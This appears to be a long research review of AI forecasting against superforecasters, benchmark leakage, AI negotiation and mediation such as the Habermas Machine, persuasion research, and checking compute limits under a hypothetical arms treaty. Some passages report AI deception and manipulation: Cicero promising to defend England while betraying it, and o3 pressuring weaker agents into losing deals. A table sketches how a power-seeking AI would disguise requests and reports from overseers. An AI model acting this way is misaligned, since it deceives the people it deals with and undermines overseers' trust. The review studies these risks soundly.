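One event can also provide several training examples if the model forecasts it at several dates. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket into 3,965 tasks. For each task, the model searched only the news available on that date, then gave probabilities, which the researchers scored against the final outcome. Their version of the Brier score adds up the errors across all the possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the earlier figures. The model scored 0.731 before training, 0.668 after training on one date per event, and 0.626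 after training on several. The additional dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. The 3,965 tasks aren't fully independent, though, because a fluke outcome distorts the score of every forecast of that event.

Forecasting also requires a change to GRPO, the common training method described earlier, which divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of the group's scores. This division is fine for writing computer programs but bad for estimating probabilities. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 10 per cent. In the nine cases out of ten when the event doesn't happen, the penalties are tiny and close together, and training pushes the forecasts down slightly. In the tenth case the penalties are large and spread out, and training pushes the forecasts up about nine times as hard. These effects balance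 and keep the model near 10 per cent. Dividing by the spread makes all the pushes about the same size, so the nine downward pushes outweigh the one upward push and the model becomes overconfident. Ye and colleagues found that the division made the probabilities steadily worse while hardly changing how often the answer the model rated most likely was right. All three of these training projects left the division out.

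### Leakage

Practice on past events is useful only if the answers stay hidden. Leakage happens when a forecaster is accidentally exposed to information from after the forecast date, which lets it look up the answer instead of predicting it.

AI models tested on past questions can easily find the answers online. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five AI models 61 past questions and let them search the web. With unrestricted search, the models scored between 48 and 69 out of 100. They then used another language model to check every search result and web page and remove anything that gave away the answer or came from after the forecast date. Scores fell by 25 to 37 points, so roughly half of each model's original score had come from finding the answer.

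Filtering search results by publication date isn't enough to keep out pages that reveal the answer. A Yahoo Finance page of share prices has an old web address and an old date in the search engine's index, but its table includes yesterday's prices. Newspapers also update old articles with the result. A language model can catch many of these cases, but it may also remove a legitimate early article that hints too strongly at the outcome, or miss a later page with no obvious date. Chai and colleagues found that scores under their filter correlated strongly with scores on live questions, which is the most useful test of whether the method works.

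Leaked answers damage training as well as testing. Over 40 per cent of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' system selected contained the answer, even though the instructions forbade it. Training on these uncleaned questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

Murphy measured how much a forecaster gains on past questions when it can see information from after the forecast date, a problem called leakage. Letting his system search today's web added 9.5 points to its Brier Index, about twice the 4.6 points it gained from having web search at all. His tests used four layers of protection against leakage, and his audit put the remaining rate at about 1.5 per cent. Leading systems often differ by only two or three points, so a moderately leaky test could easily rank them in the wrong order. For this reason, *AI forecasting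 in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, doesn't accept tests on past questions as proof that any AI system equals superforecasters. Questions whose outcomes were still unknown when the systems made their forecasts provide better evidence.

### The record against people

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), is the longest-running comparison of AI with superforecasters. Half the questions in each round are "dataset" questions, which a computer generates from sources such as share prices and conflict records. The other half are "market" questions from prediction platforms, and these more often concern one-off events. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, but AI systems answer new questions as they appear, so FRI adjusts the scores for question difficulty to make them comparable.

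Superforecasters were clearly ahead of AI at first. In early 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the superforecasters' lead was 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress. The best AI score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 over the previous year. They projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95 per cent range from January 2026 to November 2027.

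It seems to have happened a little sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading one came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41 per cent of the time (p = 0.41). For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were between 14 and 16 per cent. These results don't rule out a difference in accuracy. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, a first for a named AI system. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard.

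FRI warns that the results could shift as more questions get answers, that the uncertainty ranges overlap a lot, and that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable every month. It plans to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, but doesn't seem to have published any as of early October.

Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, in which a team of its professional forecasters (the "Pros") and a team of the best AI "bots" answer the same questions over the same period. A score below zero means the bots were less accurate than the Pros.

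| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

For a year the bots made no visible progress against the Pros, and then most of the gap disappeared. Metaculus calls the spring 2026 tournament a narrow win for the Pros, but not a statistically significant one (p = 0.247). The Pros did better on 64 per cent of the 99 shared questions, but when the bots won, they often won by more. Individual Pros still looked stronger than individual bots, and nine of the ten outscored every bot. That ranking is less reliable than the team result, because comparing so many entrants leaves more room for luck.

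The improvement was faster than Metaculus had expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would pass its Pros by mid-2027. The projection covered general models with a standard prompt, which trail the specialised systems in the bot team.

In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants that no AI had won before. According to the Hindustan Times, the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The cup is a weaker test than the contest with the Pros. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and it awards points for being close to the answer for a long time, which suits a bot that can update its forecasts day and night. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among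 the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

### Is the parity real?

Several of the objections come from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the matter, though the objections may still be right.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects mainly that the benchmark compares a single set of human predictions from 2024 with AI predictions on entirely different questions, so the result depends heavily on statistical adjustment. New systems can also be entered every two weeks, so one might eventually beat the human score by luck. The human sample is small, with 39 superforecasters and only 57 market questions from their round that now have answers (Dominus, *The Copier Line*, 2026). But Dominus also checked whether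 this mix of questions had distorted the human score and found almost no effect. The Metaculus contest avoids the problem by giving humans and AI the same questions at the same time, and it too ended nearly even. The old baseline is a good reason to distrust the exact ranking, but it probably doesn't explain the near tie.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* (2025) thought that comparing one AI model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters was unfair to the AI, since a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. This matters less for the top systems, which combine several forecasts themselves. For example, the xAI entry that Bastani and colleagues describe averaged eight forecasts.

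Another complaint is that many of the questions reward looking up data. FRI accepts this about dataset questions, where the work largely consists of finding past figures and calculating how often something has happened. Good Judgment expects people to keep their advantage where data are sparse and the situation is changing, as in much of geopolitics. In spring 2026 the market questions seemed to support this: Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives the superforecasters a lead of 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. By August, Cassi's system was ahead by 76.6 to 75.6. (The superforecasters' forecasts hadn't changed. Their index fell because the pool of questions had become harder.)

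Telling the Future suggests that judgement may matter less than forecasters think. People often rely on it because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI system can do a week's research in half an hour. One system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents to answer a single tournament question.

The most serious doubt is that a system could do quite well on ForecastBench's market questions by repeating the market price. The benchmark shows every forecaster the prediction market's price for each of these questions, as it stood ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none was demonstrably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

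Seeing the market price helps a weak forecaster a great deal. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without it, close to the 50 they would have got by always forecasting 50 per cent. With it they scored 68.1, though copying it would have scored 70.9. Cassi's system also openly uses the price, asking a model to reconsider whenever its forecast is far from the market's. The superforecasters had the same information, and some of them mention it in their written reasoning, so the comparison between Cassi and the humans is still fair, but it mostly measures the ability to improve on a market price.

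Diplomats often wouldn't have a market price to use, because nobody runs a busy market on whether a particular minister will accept a particular inspection clause. Murphy's results give some idea of how well a strong system forecasts without one. On past market questions, his system scored 77.1 using web search alone, which was far better than guessing but below the market price's 81.5. With both web search and the market price, it scored about 84.

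### How much better could forecasts get?

Some events may be close to unpredictable, in which case AI will level off not far above the best people. Daniel Reeves, who argues for this view, co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 per cent for sports and 6 per cent for film takings. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) replies that these percentages understate the markets' achievement. For sports, the market's gain over the statistical model was half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. Sports leagues also work hard to keep matches unpredictable. The post gives about a 70 per cent chance that AI will go well beyond top humans.

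Even if Reeves is right, cheap forecasts could matter for coordination. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, two delegations could afford to ask about every clause of a draft. But many of their questions would be of kinds that these tournaments hardly cover.

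### If we sign, what happens?

Suppose Norvia wants to know how likely Palen is to cut its missile force if both countries accept inspections. This is a conditional forecast, and almost any negotiation depends on several of them. About a year ago, FRI tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author interviewed FRI's researchers. A better test is on the way, and the researchers expect AI to improve gradually, though they think it is still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

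It is also harder to train AI to make conditional forecasts, because a forecast can never be scored if its condition isn't met. If the two countries reject inspections, nobody learns what would have happened had they accepted. Developers could still train AI on forecasts whose conditions were met, but those conditions may not resemble the proposals that governments reject.

Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose relations between Norvia and Palen are equally likely to turn out warm or tense. If they are warm, the countries have an 80 per cent chance of signing and a 1 per cent chance of war. If they are tense, they have a 20 per cent chance of signing and a 9 per cent chance of war. The treaty itself does nothing. The correct forecasts are then:

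P(war, if they sign) = (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 9%) = 2.6%

P(war, if they don't) = (0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 9%) = 7.4%

Signing the treaty just reflects warm relations, so a minister who saw only these two numbers would wrongly conclude that the treaty cut the risk of war by about two-thirds. The minister needs a causal forecast, which estimates what the treaty would change with everything else held the same.

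One way to approximate this is to ask for forecasts under every combination of the other relevant factors, such as warm relations with a treaty and warm relations without one. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team, but an AI system could forecast them all for more money. At least one company tries something similar, but Astral Codex Ten knows of no study showing how well it works. The method also depends on someone thinking of the right factors.

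FRI is trying to measure causal forecasting with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what that decision caused, which is impossible with real history. It is unclear whether skill at predicting a game with fixed rules carries over to predicting what governments do.

### Looking further ahead

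Arms agreements are supposed to last for years, but the tests on which AI has recently done well mostly cover a few months. The Metaculus Cup, for example, runs for four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement is still better for longer-range forecasts, but he says good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this properly.

The usual training methods don't help much with long-range forecasts, because they rely on events that happened between the end of the model's training data and today. If that gap is one year, researchers can't train the model on five-year forecasts. They could in principle train a model only on old text and ask it about the decades that followed, but they would have to keep every later fact out of the training data.

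Another option is to check whether long-range forecasts are consistent with one another. A system that gives a treaty a 30 per cent chance of surviving until 2028 shouldn't give it a 40 per cent chance of surviving until 2030. Chandak and colleagues' training improved consistency on questions reaching to 2028, by 44 per cent on one measure and 19 per cent on another. Consistency is desirable, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

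The parties to an agreement about AI would also need to forecast AI progress, which even good forecasters have done badly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks to humanity. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 of the short-term questions and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the AI advances that then happened, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

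Forecasters may also have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. In FRI's survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench human baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Five months later, FRI reported likely parity. Parity isn't a clear win, so these forecasts could still prove right. AI forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress too. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, human and AI superforecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year, and counts this among their failures.

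People disagree about the cause. Because AI abilities tend to rise together, what look like many separate mistakes may be one mistake repeated, in which case future forecasts might be fine. Or the standard technique, which starts from how often something has happened before and adjusts a little, may work badly in a field that changes this fast. If so, AI systems trained to imitate good forecasters, or rewarded on questions where that technique usually works well, could learn the same weakness.

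Telling a system to assume faster progress doesn't fix it. FRI's researchers told the blog's author that an AI forecaster told to assume this raises its numbers on every question about AI, without working out what faster progress would lead to. Norvia and Palen could instead ask what a limit on AI training would achieve if progress were fast, but they would again need a conditional forecast.

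## How good is AI at bargaining and mediation, and do the same skills serve manipulation?

Even with good forecasts, Norvia and Palen would have to agree on terms. Leading AI models now reach a deal in nearly every simple price negotiation, but they are worse at trading concessions across several issues, which is much of what treaty negotiators do. AI mediation had encouraging results in one large experiment but has had very little testing in real disputes. AI has also become very good at persuasion, which uses many of the same skills.

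### How sensible people miss good deals

If the buyer of the used car would pay up to £5,000 and the seller would accept as little as £4,000, the £1,000 between those limits is the surplus they have to divide. Economists call the limits reservation prices. Bargaining over a single price is efficient if a sale happens whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's. The price only determines how they split the surplus.

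Efficiency would be easy if the buyer and seller knew each other's limits. Suppose the seller, whose own limit is £4,000, knows only that the buyer's is equally likely to be £5,000 or £4,300, and that she can name one final price. Asking for £4,300 earns her a certain £300. Asking for £5,000 earns her £1,000 half the time, or £500 on average, so she asks for £5,000. But half the time the buyer's limit is £4,300, and a sale that would have created £300 of surplus doesn't happen, even though neither person has made a mistake. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, in general, no bargaining rules can completely remove this problem when neither side knows the other's limit, unless an outsider puts in money or the rules make somebody trade at a loss.

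Most negotiations cover more than a price, which makes them harder but also gives the two sides more to gain. For example, the seller might have a roof rack worth £20 to her and £150 to the buyer. Leaving it out of the sale wastes £130 they could have shared. A deal with several parts is efficient when no change to it would help one side without hurting the other, and finding such a deal depends on knowing what each side cares about most.

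### Nearly everyone closes the deal

In 2022 Meta built Cicero, an early landmark, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances in private conversation. In 40 online games, it scored more than twice its human opponents' average. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes Cicero as a language model coupled with a planning module that proposed joint moves. Researchers now mostly test general-purpose models, which have no purpose-built planner.

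Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine large language models (LLMs) on a bargain between a supplier and a shop. The shop knows whether demand for the product will be high or low, while the supplier knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. The economics of this game are well understood, so the researchers could calculate what perfectly rational players would do if they updated their beliefs correctly after every offer. They compared this benchmark with 2,160 negotiations in which each model played against a copy of itself.

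| Measure | AI models | Rational benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible surplus, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of possible surplus, counting delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

The figure in the last row depends on a penalty for delay that the researchers chose. They told the models that each extra round would shrink a side's payoff by between 10 and 60 per cent. A round between two AI systems takes seconds, so Liang and Xu treat the figure as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses. The figure would matter more if each offer had to go back to two cabinets for approval.

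Stronger models were also much safer to use. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest group (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) in none. Developers have since released better models.

However, the choice of model affected who got the surplus. Playing against themselves, OpenAI's models gave the buyer an average of 40 per cent of it, Google's 50 per cent and Alibaba's 70 per cent. Two governments that agreed to let AI negotiate for them might therefore have to bargain over whose model to use.

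When models reach a deal 99 per cent of the time, the deal rate barely distinguishes them, so newer tests measure how well each model does for its own side. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated counterpart whose secret limit, urgency and style were known to the researchers but not to the models. The researchers could therefore calculate the best possible strategy, which is not normally possible in bargaining, and measure how far each model fell short of it. Each of 13 models played 1,800 price negotiations as buyer or seller.

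All but one of the models closed at least 95 per cent of the possible deals. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model included for comparison. Among the models that closed at least 97 per cent, the share of the surplus each model won ranged from 52 per cent for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Doubao closed the most deals, largely by conceding quickly. The best models earned about 77 per cent of what the ideal strategy would have earned.

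These scores are less worrying if the goal is for two rivals to reach an agreement. In a negotiation about price alone, a model that wins 52 per cent of the surplus leaves the other 48 per cent to its counterpart, so none is wasted. The models already reach an agreement in this game almost every time one is possible.

### Knowing what the other side wants

AI negotiators do worse when they have to settle more than a price. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI buyers and sellers negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including the delivery date, the warranty and the colour. In some negotiations, one side received a ranked list of what the other side cared about. A skilled bargainer would use the list to give way on terms it cared little about and ask for something valuable in return.

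The models' written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly and early. But when the seller was given a list of the buyer's priorities, its average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719, on a scale where 0 is as bad as walking away and 1 is ideal. Talks also failed more often, 22 per cent of the time with the list and 13 per cent without it. The sellers mostly used this information to please the buyer without asking for anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price anyone mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

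To fix this, the researchers also had the model plan a trade before each offer by stating what it would give and what it wanted in exchange. The offers looked more sensible, but the deals were no better. One side would propose a reasonable trade, and the other would reply with a different reasonable trade that was incompatible with the first.

The main experiment used a Qwen3 model from 2025, and newer models may well have improved. Zhang and colleagues gave some models extra information about the simulated counterpart. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities of the counterpart's possible limits and styles closed only about 1 per cent of the gap between its usual results and those of the ideal strategy. Telling it the actual limit and style closed the whole gap. Bargainers mostly have to work with probabilities, but a mediator can sometimes learn the facts because both sides confide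 in it.

The car experiment offers a little more evidence that shared information helps, but only for pairs who reached a deal. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the average distance between their completed deals and the best achievable ones fell from 0.084 to 0.053 on the researchers' scale. However, the share of talks that failed also rose, from 5 to 13 per cent.

### What practice teaches

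Developers can train models directly on bargains with known payoffs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a mid-sized Qwen3 model to sell a product to one of three buyers with secret budgets in at most seven messages. A sale scored between 0 and 1, depending on how much of the gap between its cost and the list price the model kept. Failing to sell scored 0, and breaking the rules, for example by selling at a loss, scored −1.

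The model learned in three stages. In the first 12 rounds of training it stopped selling at a loss. From then until about the 30th round it mainly learned to close more sales, though at poor prices. After that it began to open at the list price, sound out each buyer and concentrate on the richest one. By the 72nd round it was closing 83 per cent of sales, compared with 68 per cent for GPT-5.1, and keeping 70 per cent of the available profit on the sales it closed, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-5.1.

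In a further test with five buyers and less predictable budgets, the trained model still earned more overall, but it closed only 71 per cent of its sales, while GPT-5.1 closed 95 per cent. Most of the deals it missed were therefore probably available. It had learned to hold out for high prices at the risk of losing some buyers. That is fine for a shop with other customers, but a diplomat with the same habits would sometimes win an excellent treaty and sometimes get none. When the alternative to a treaty is an arms race, the harm from failing to agree could far outweigh the benefit of better terms.

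Bergemann and colleagues first trained small models to imitate transcripts of a stronger bargainer. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but made some of them far too stubborn. One seller's rate of completed sales fell from 97 to 49 per cent. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to 99 per cent but wiped out the gain in surplus. The reward was zero both for walking away from a bad deal and for accepting one, so training gave the model no incentive to reject bad deals. A developer can change this with an explicit penalty, but somebody has to decide how bad a failed negotiation is compared with a bad agreement, which for a treaty is a political judgement.

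### Agreements that have to work afterwards

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) goes further than most tests by simulating what happens once the agreements take effect. AI models represent six imaginary countries that negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's markets. A simulator checks whether the terms are valid, then calculates what each country can deliver and how its economy fares over five years. If an exporter promises two partners more in total than it can produce, both get less than they expected, and when a country grants one supplier 30 per cent of its market, the others share the remaining 70 per cent.

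In a simulated economy, a language model told to reason step by step reached agreement in 75 per cent of cases, but its country ended with an economic score of only 57.1 out of 100. An agent that kept notes on how its earlier agreements had turned out scored 68.8. It improved from 58.2 to 73.2 over 20 runs, though real states get far fewer attempts. The simulation is much simpler than a real economy and its formulas are invented, so the scores don't predict what AI would do for anyone's trade. They do show that a model can reach agreement often without the agreements achieving much.

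Businesses already use AI to bargain. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart uses agents from Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. In these negotiations, one side writes the rules, the stakes are low and a court can enforce the result.

### Drafting a statement that everyone can accept

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works like this:

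1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model reads all the opinions and drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. A second model predicts how much each member would agree with each draft, using that member's written opinion. This gives a predicted ranking of the drafts for every person.
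4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots and holds a simulated election.
5. The members see the leading drafts, rank them for real and write criticisms of the winner.
6. The system repeats the drafting and the simulated election with the criticisms included, and the members choose between the original statement and the revised one.

The election compares the drafts in pairs. Suppose five residents are discussing whether to close their street to cars, and the system has three drafts: close it, close it at weekends, or leave it open. It predicts that two residents would rank them in that order, two would rank them in the reverse order, and one would put weekend closure first and full closure second. If the system counted only first choices, full closure and no closure would tie with two votes each, and weekend closure would come last with one. In the paired comparisons, weekend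 closure wins because it beats each of the other drafts by three to two.

The system produces statements that people endorse mainly because it predicts and counts votes in a simulated election, and less because it drafts well. The researchers found this by removing parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system in experiments with 5,734 participants. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. It wrote them in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. Participants' opinions often moved closer together during the process. The findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

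Seeking common ground can let the majority's view crowd out everyone else's. In these experiments, the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the round of criticism, the revised statements gave the minority somewhat more weight than its share. Whether that is a fault depends on what the group wants from a mediator, and designers can adjust the balance by changing how the system counts votes.

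The experiments measured agreement with a piece of text. Nobody had to give up money, land or weapons afterwards, and endorsing a balanced paragraph about the voting age is much easier than honouring it when that means giving something up. The system also does only part of a mediator's job. It doesn't get people to negotiate, check whether their claims are true or stop one of them from dominating the conversation.

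The simulated votes could also be less fair than they appear. If the second model is worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in a regional dialect or struggle to explain themselves, their simulated votes will be wrong more often. Because the model predicts votes from written opinions, a resident who understands the system might also get a better result by pretending to hold a more extreme view. The later rounds, in which people cast their own votes, reduce the harm from both problems but don't eliminate it.

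*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a related method with about 140 Israelis and Palestinians from April to July 2024. It combined language models with a ranking method that favours statements with support on both sides. At least 84 per cent of participants on each side agreed with each of the resulting statements, which included demands to world leaders. That much agreement is remarkable during a war, but the participants were already working for peace, and the people who most need a mediator would usually refuse to join such an exercise. None of the participants could commit a government or an armed group to anything.

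### Persuasion

The mediator's second model predicts which words a particular person will accept, which a political campaign or a fraudster would also want to know.

AI is already good at changing minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less. Supplying a lot of information worked best, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The participants had agreed to a conversation, so the study can't show how many voters would choose to have one outside a study.

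Hackenburg and colleagues later compared AI with professionals in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026). AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because they show that people acted on what they had heard, rather than only changing their answers in a survey.

Something like manipulation can also appear when nobody trains for it. In a tournament of 15,000 negotiations, Bergemann and colleagues included some in which the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so any sale would mean a loss for at least one of them. As the buyer, OpenAI's o3 got sellers to accept a loss in 5 per cent of these cases, while no other buyer did so in more than 0.4 per cent. GPT-4.1 accepted a loss in 11.5 per cent of the cases where it was selling to o3. The instructions encouraged firm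 bargaining and pressure tactics, and these tactics worked best on the weakest opponents.

An older example is Cicero, which Meta had tried to make largely honest. But *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England in the North Sea. Cicero then promised to defend England there, and told Germany when England believed the promise.

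### The same skills in three jobs

A mediator, a manipulator and an AI system seeking power against its overseers' wishes would all benefit from understanding people, choosing words well and planning ahead, though they need these skills to different degrees.

| Skill | Mediator | Manipulator | System seeking power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling beliefs and interests | Needs it for every party, including what each could give up | Needs it for the target, especially fears and mistaken beliefs | Needs it for anyone who could grant access or intervene |
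| Finding words a person will accept | Has to satisfy several people with the same text | Has to satisfy one person at a time, and can tell each a different story | Has to make requests and reports look routine |
| Planning over several turns | Useful, but a fixed procedure can replace much of it | Useful for a long deception, less so for a single conversation | Essential, perhaps over months and many people |

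The overlap is largest in the first row. A model that understands what Palen's defence minister is afraid of can help to write a clause that reassures him or a message that frightens him. Adapting the Habermas Machine for manipulation would take far less work than building it did. Its predictor estimates how much each resident will agree with each draft. Someone could keep the predictor and replace the election with an instruction to find whichever message moves one undecided resident towards full closure.

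The three jobs differ most in how much planning they require. The Habermas Machine hardly plans, because its designers fixed the sequence of drafts, votes and criticisms in advance. A system trying to gain power, the most dangerous of the three jobs, would need to pursue a hidden aim through many separate steps. An AI mediator built around a fixed procedure therefore wouldn't contribute much to that ability.

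Cosentino and colleagues conclude that models need training on whole negotiations, so that they learn to predict replies and search through sequences of offers. Such training would fix the weakness the researchers found, but it would also give a manipulator the skill that current models seem to lack. Liu and colleagues taught a mid-sized model much of this skill in only 72 rounds of adjustment.

### Can anyone separate them?

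Building a good mediator probably also means building much of the skill needed for manipulation. But the finished system won't necessarily manipulate people, because what it does with its understanding of them also depends on its objective, on who can see its work and on whether people can refuse.

Harmful skill isn't simply a by-product of useful skill, because the training objective influences what a system becomes good at. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, training for persuasion reduced accuracy. Training a mediator to produce statements that all sides still accept after checking the facts would instead encourage accuracy. Training for a seller's profit produced a model that gave up many sales, which would be a serious defect in a mediator. A bad actor could still train a system for a different objective.

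Transparency prevents some kinds of manipulation. Cicero's deception of England worked because each player could see only its own conversations. If Norvia and Palen always receive the same draft at the same time, the mediator can't promise each of them something different. They could also limit how much persuasive language the system can use, which might make some bargains both safer and better. When Liang and Xu removed the written messages and let the models exchange only numerical offers, their main findings held, although the split of the surplus between buyer and seller changed. Zhang and colleagues' models did worse when the counterpart's messages gave honest clues to its attitude, partly because a friendly tone led them to concede too much.

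Each side's right to reject a draft also helps, but it doesn't stop a mediator from quietly choosing among drafts that both would accept. Perhaps the residents would be equally willing to accept weekend closure with or without parking permits. A mediator that preferred permits could show them only that version, and everyone would freely agree to it. The residents could guard against this by publishing all the drafts and the predicted votes, so that anyone could repeat the count. Two governments would find that harder. A mediator is useful to them because it keeps confidential what each is willing to concede, and the predicted votes would reveal this.

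In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) propose a research field devoted to the skills of cooperation. They divide these into understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments that others can believe, and building institutions, meaning shared rules and procedures. They accept that progress on these skills could also improve deception and coercion, and that a group that cooperates well may use that ability against outsiders. They and others hope for differential progress, which means finding the skills that help cooperation more than coercion and advancing those first.

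Evidence from bargaining and mediation suggests that improving AI's understanding of others is a poor way to help coordination without equally helping manipulation, since every manipulator wants that understanding. Improving its ability to make commitments is better but still mixed, because believable promises and believable threats rely on much the same mechanisms. Institutions look most promising. A group seeking agreement benefits from a procedure that shows everyone the same text, lets them criticise it and counts their votes by a public rule, but this procedure is nearly useless to someone trying to manipulate one person in private. It may not be enough by itself, though. Much of the Habermas Machine's success came from predicting people's votes as well as counting them, and a manipulator would want to keep the predictor.

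Researchers could test how far mediation skill can improve without improving persuasion by training a model only on mediation and then running the 2025 persuasion experiment on it. If its persuasion score rose as fast as its mediation score, the case that mediation is safe to accelerate would be much weaker. If its accuracy held steady and its persuasion score barely changed, developers would have a good reason to accelerate mediation.

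## How close is the technology for checking an agreement on AI?

If two countries agree to limit AI, each will want to check that the other is complying. Inspectors could already count the chips at a site that its owner has declared and confirm that they are switched off. They would find it much harder to determine what a running data centre has computed when its owner might be trying to deceive them. The equipment needed to check this exists mostly as designs and early prototypes.

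### One agreement to check

War on the Rocks uses a deliberately demanding example in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation on certain AI chips, and to let the other side monitor it. Both can keep developing AI, but each gets some warning of what the other is building. Inspectors have to find out where the chips are, what they computed and whether anyone is hiding more of them.

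The size of the limit determines how precise the inspectors need to be. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out, European, American and British rules have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. Suppose Norvia and Palen choose the same limit, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100. One run at the limit then needs

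10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours

A site with 10,000 chips can do that in 29 days, or about 8 per cent of its yearly capacity. Inspectors who can account for 95 per cent of the chips' time could therefore rule out a secret run. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run takes only 0.8 per cent of yearly capacity, and those inspectors could easily miss it.

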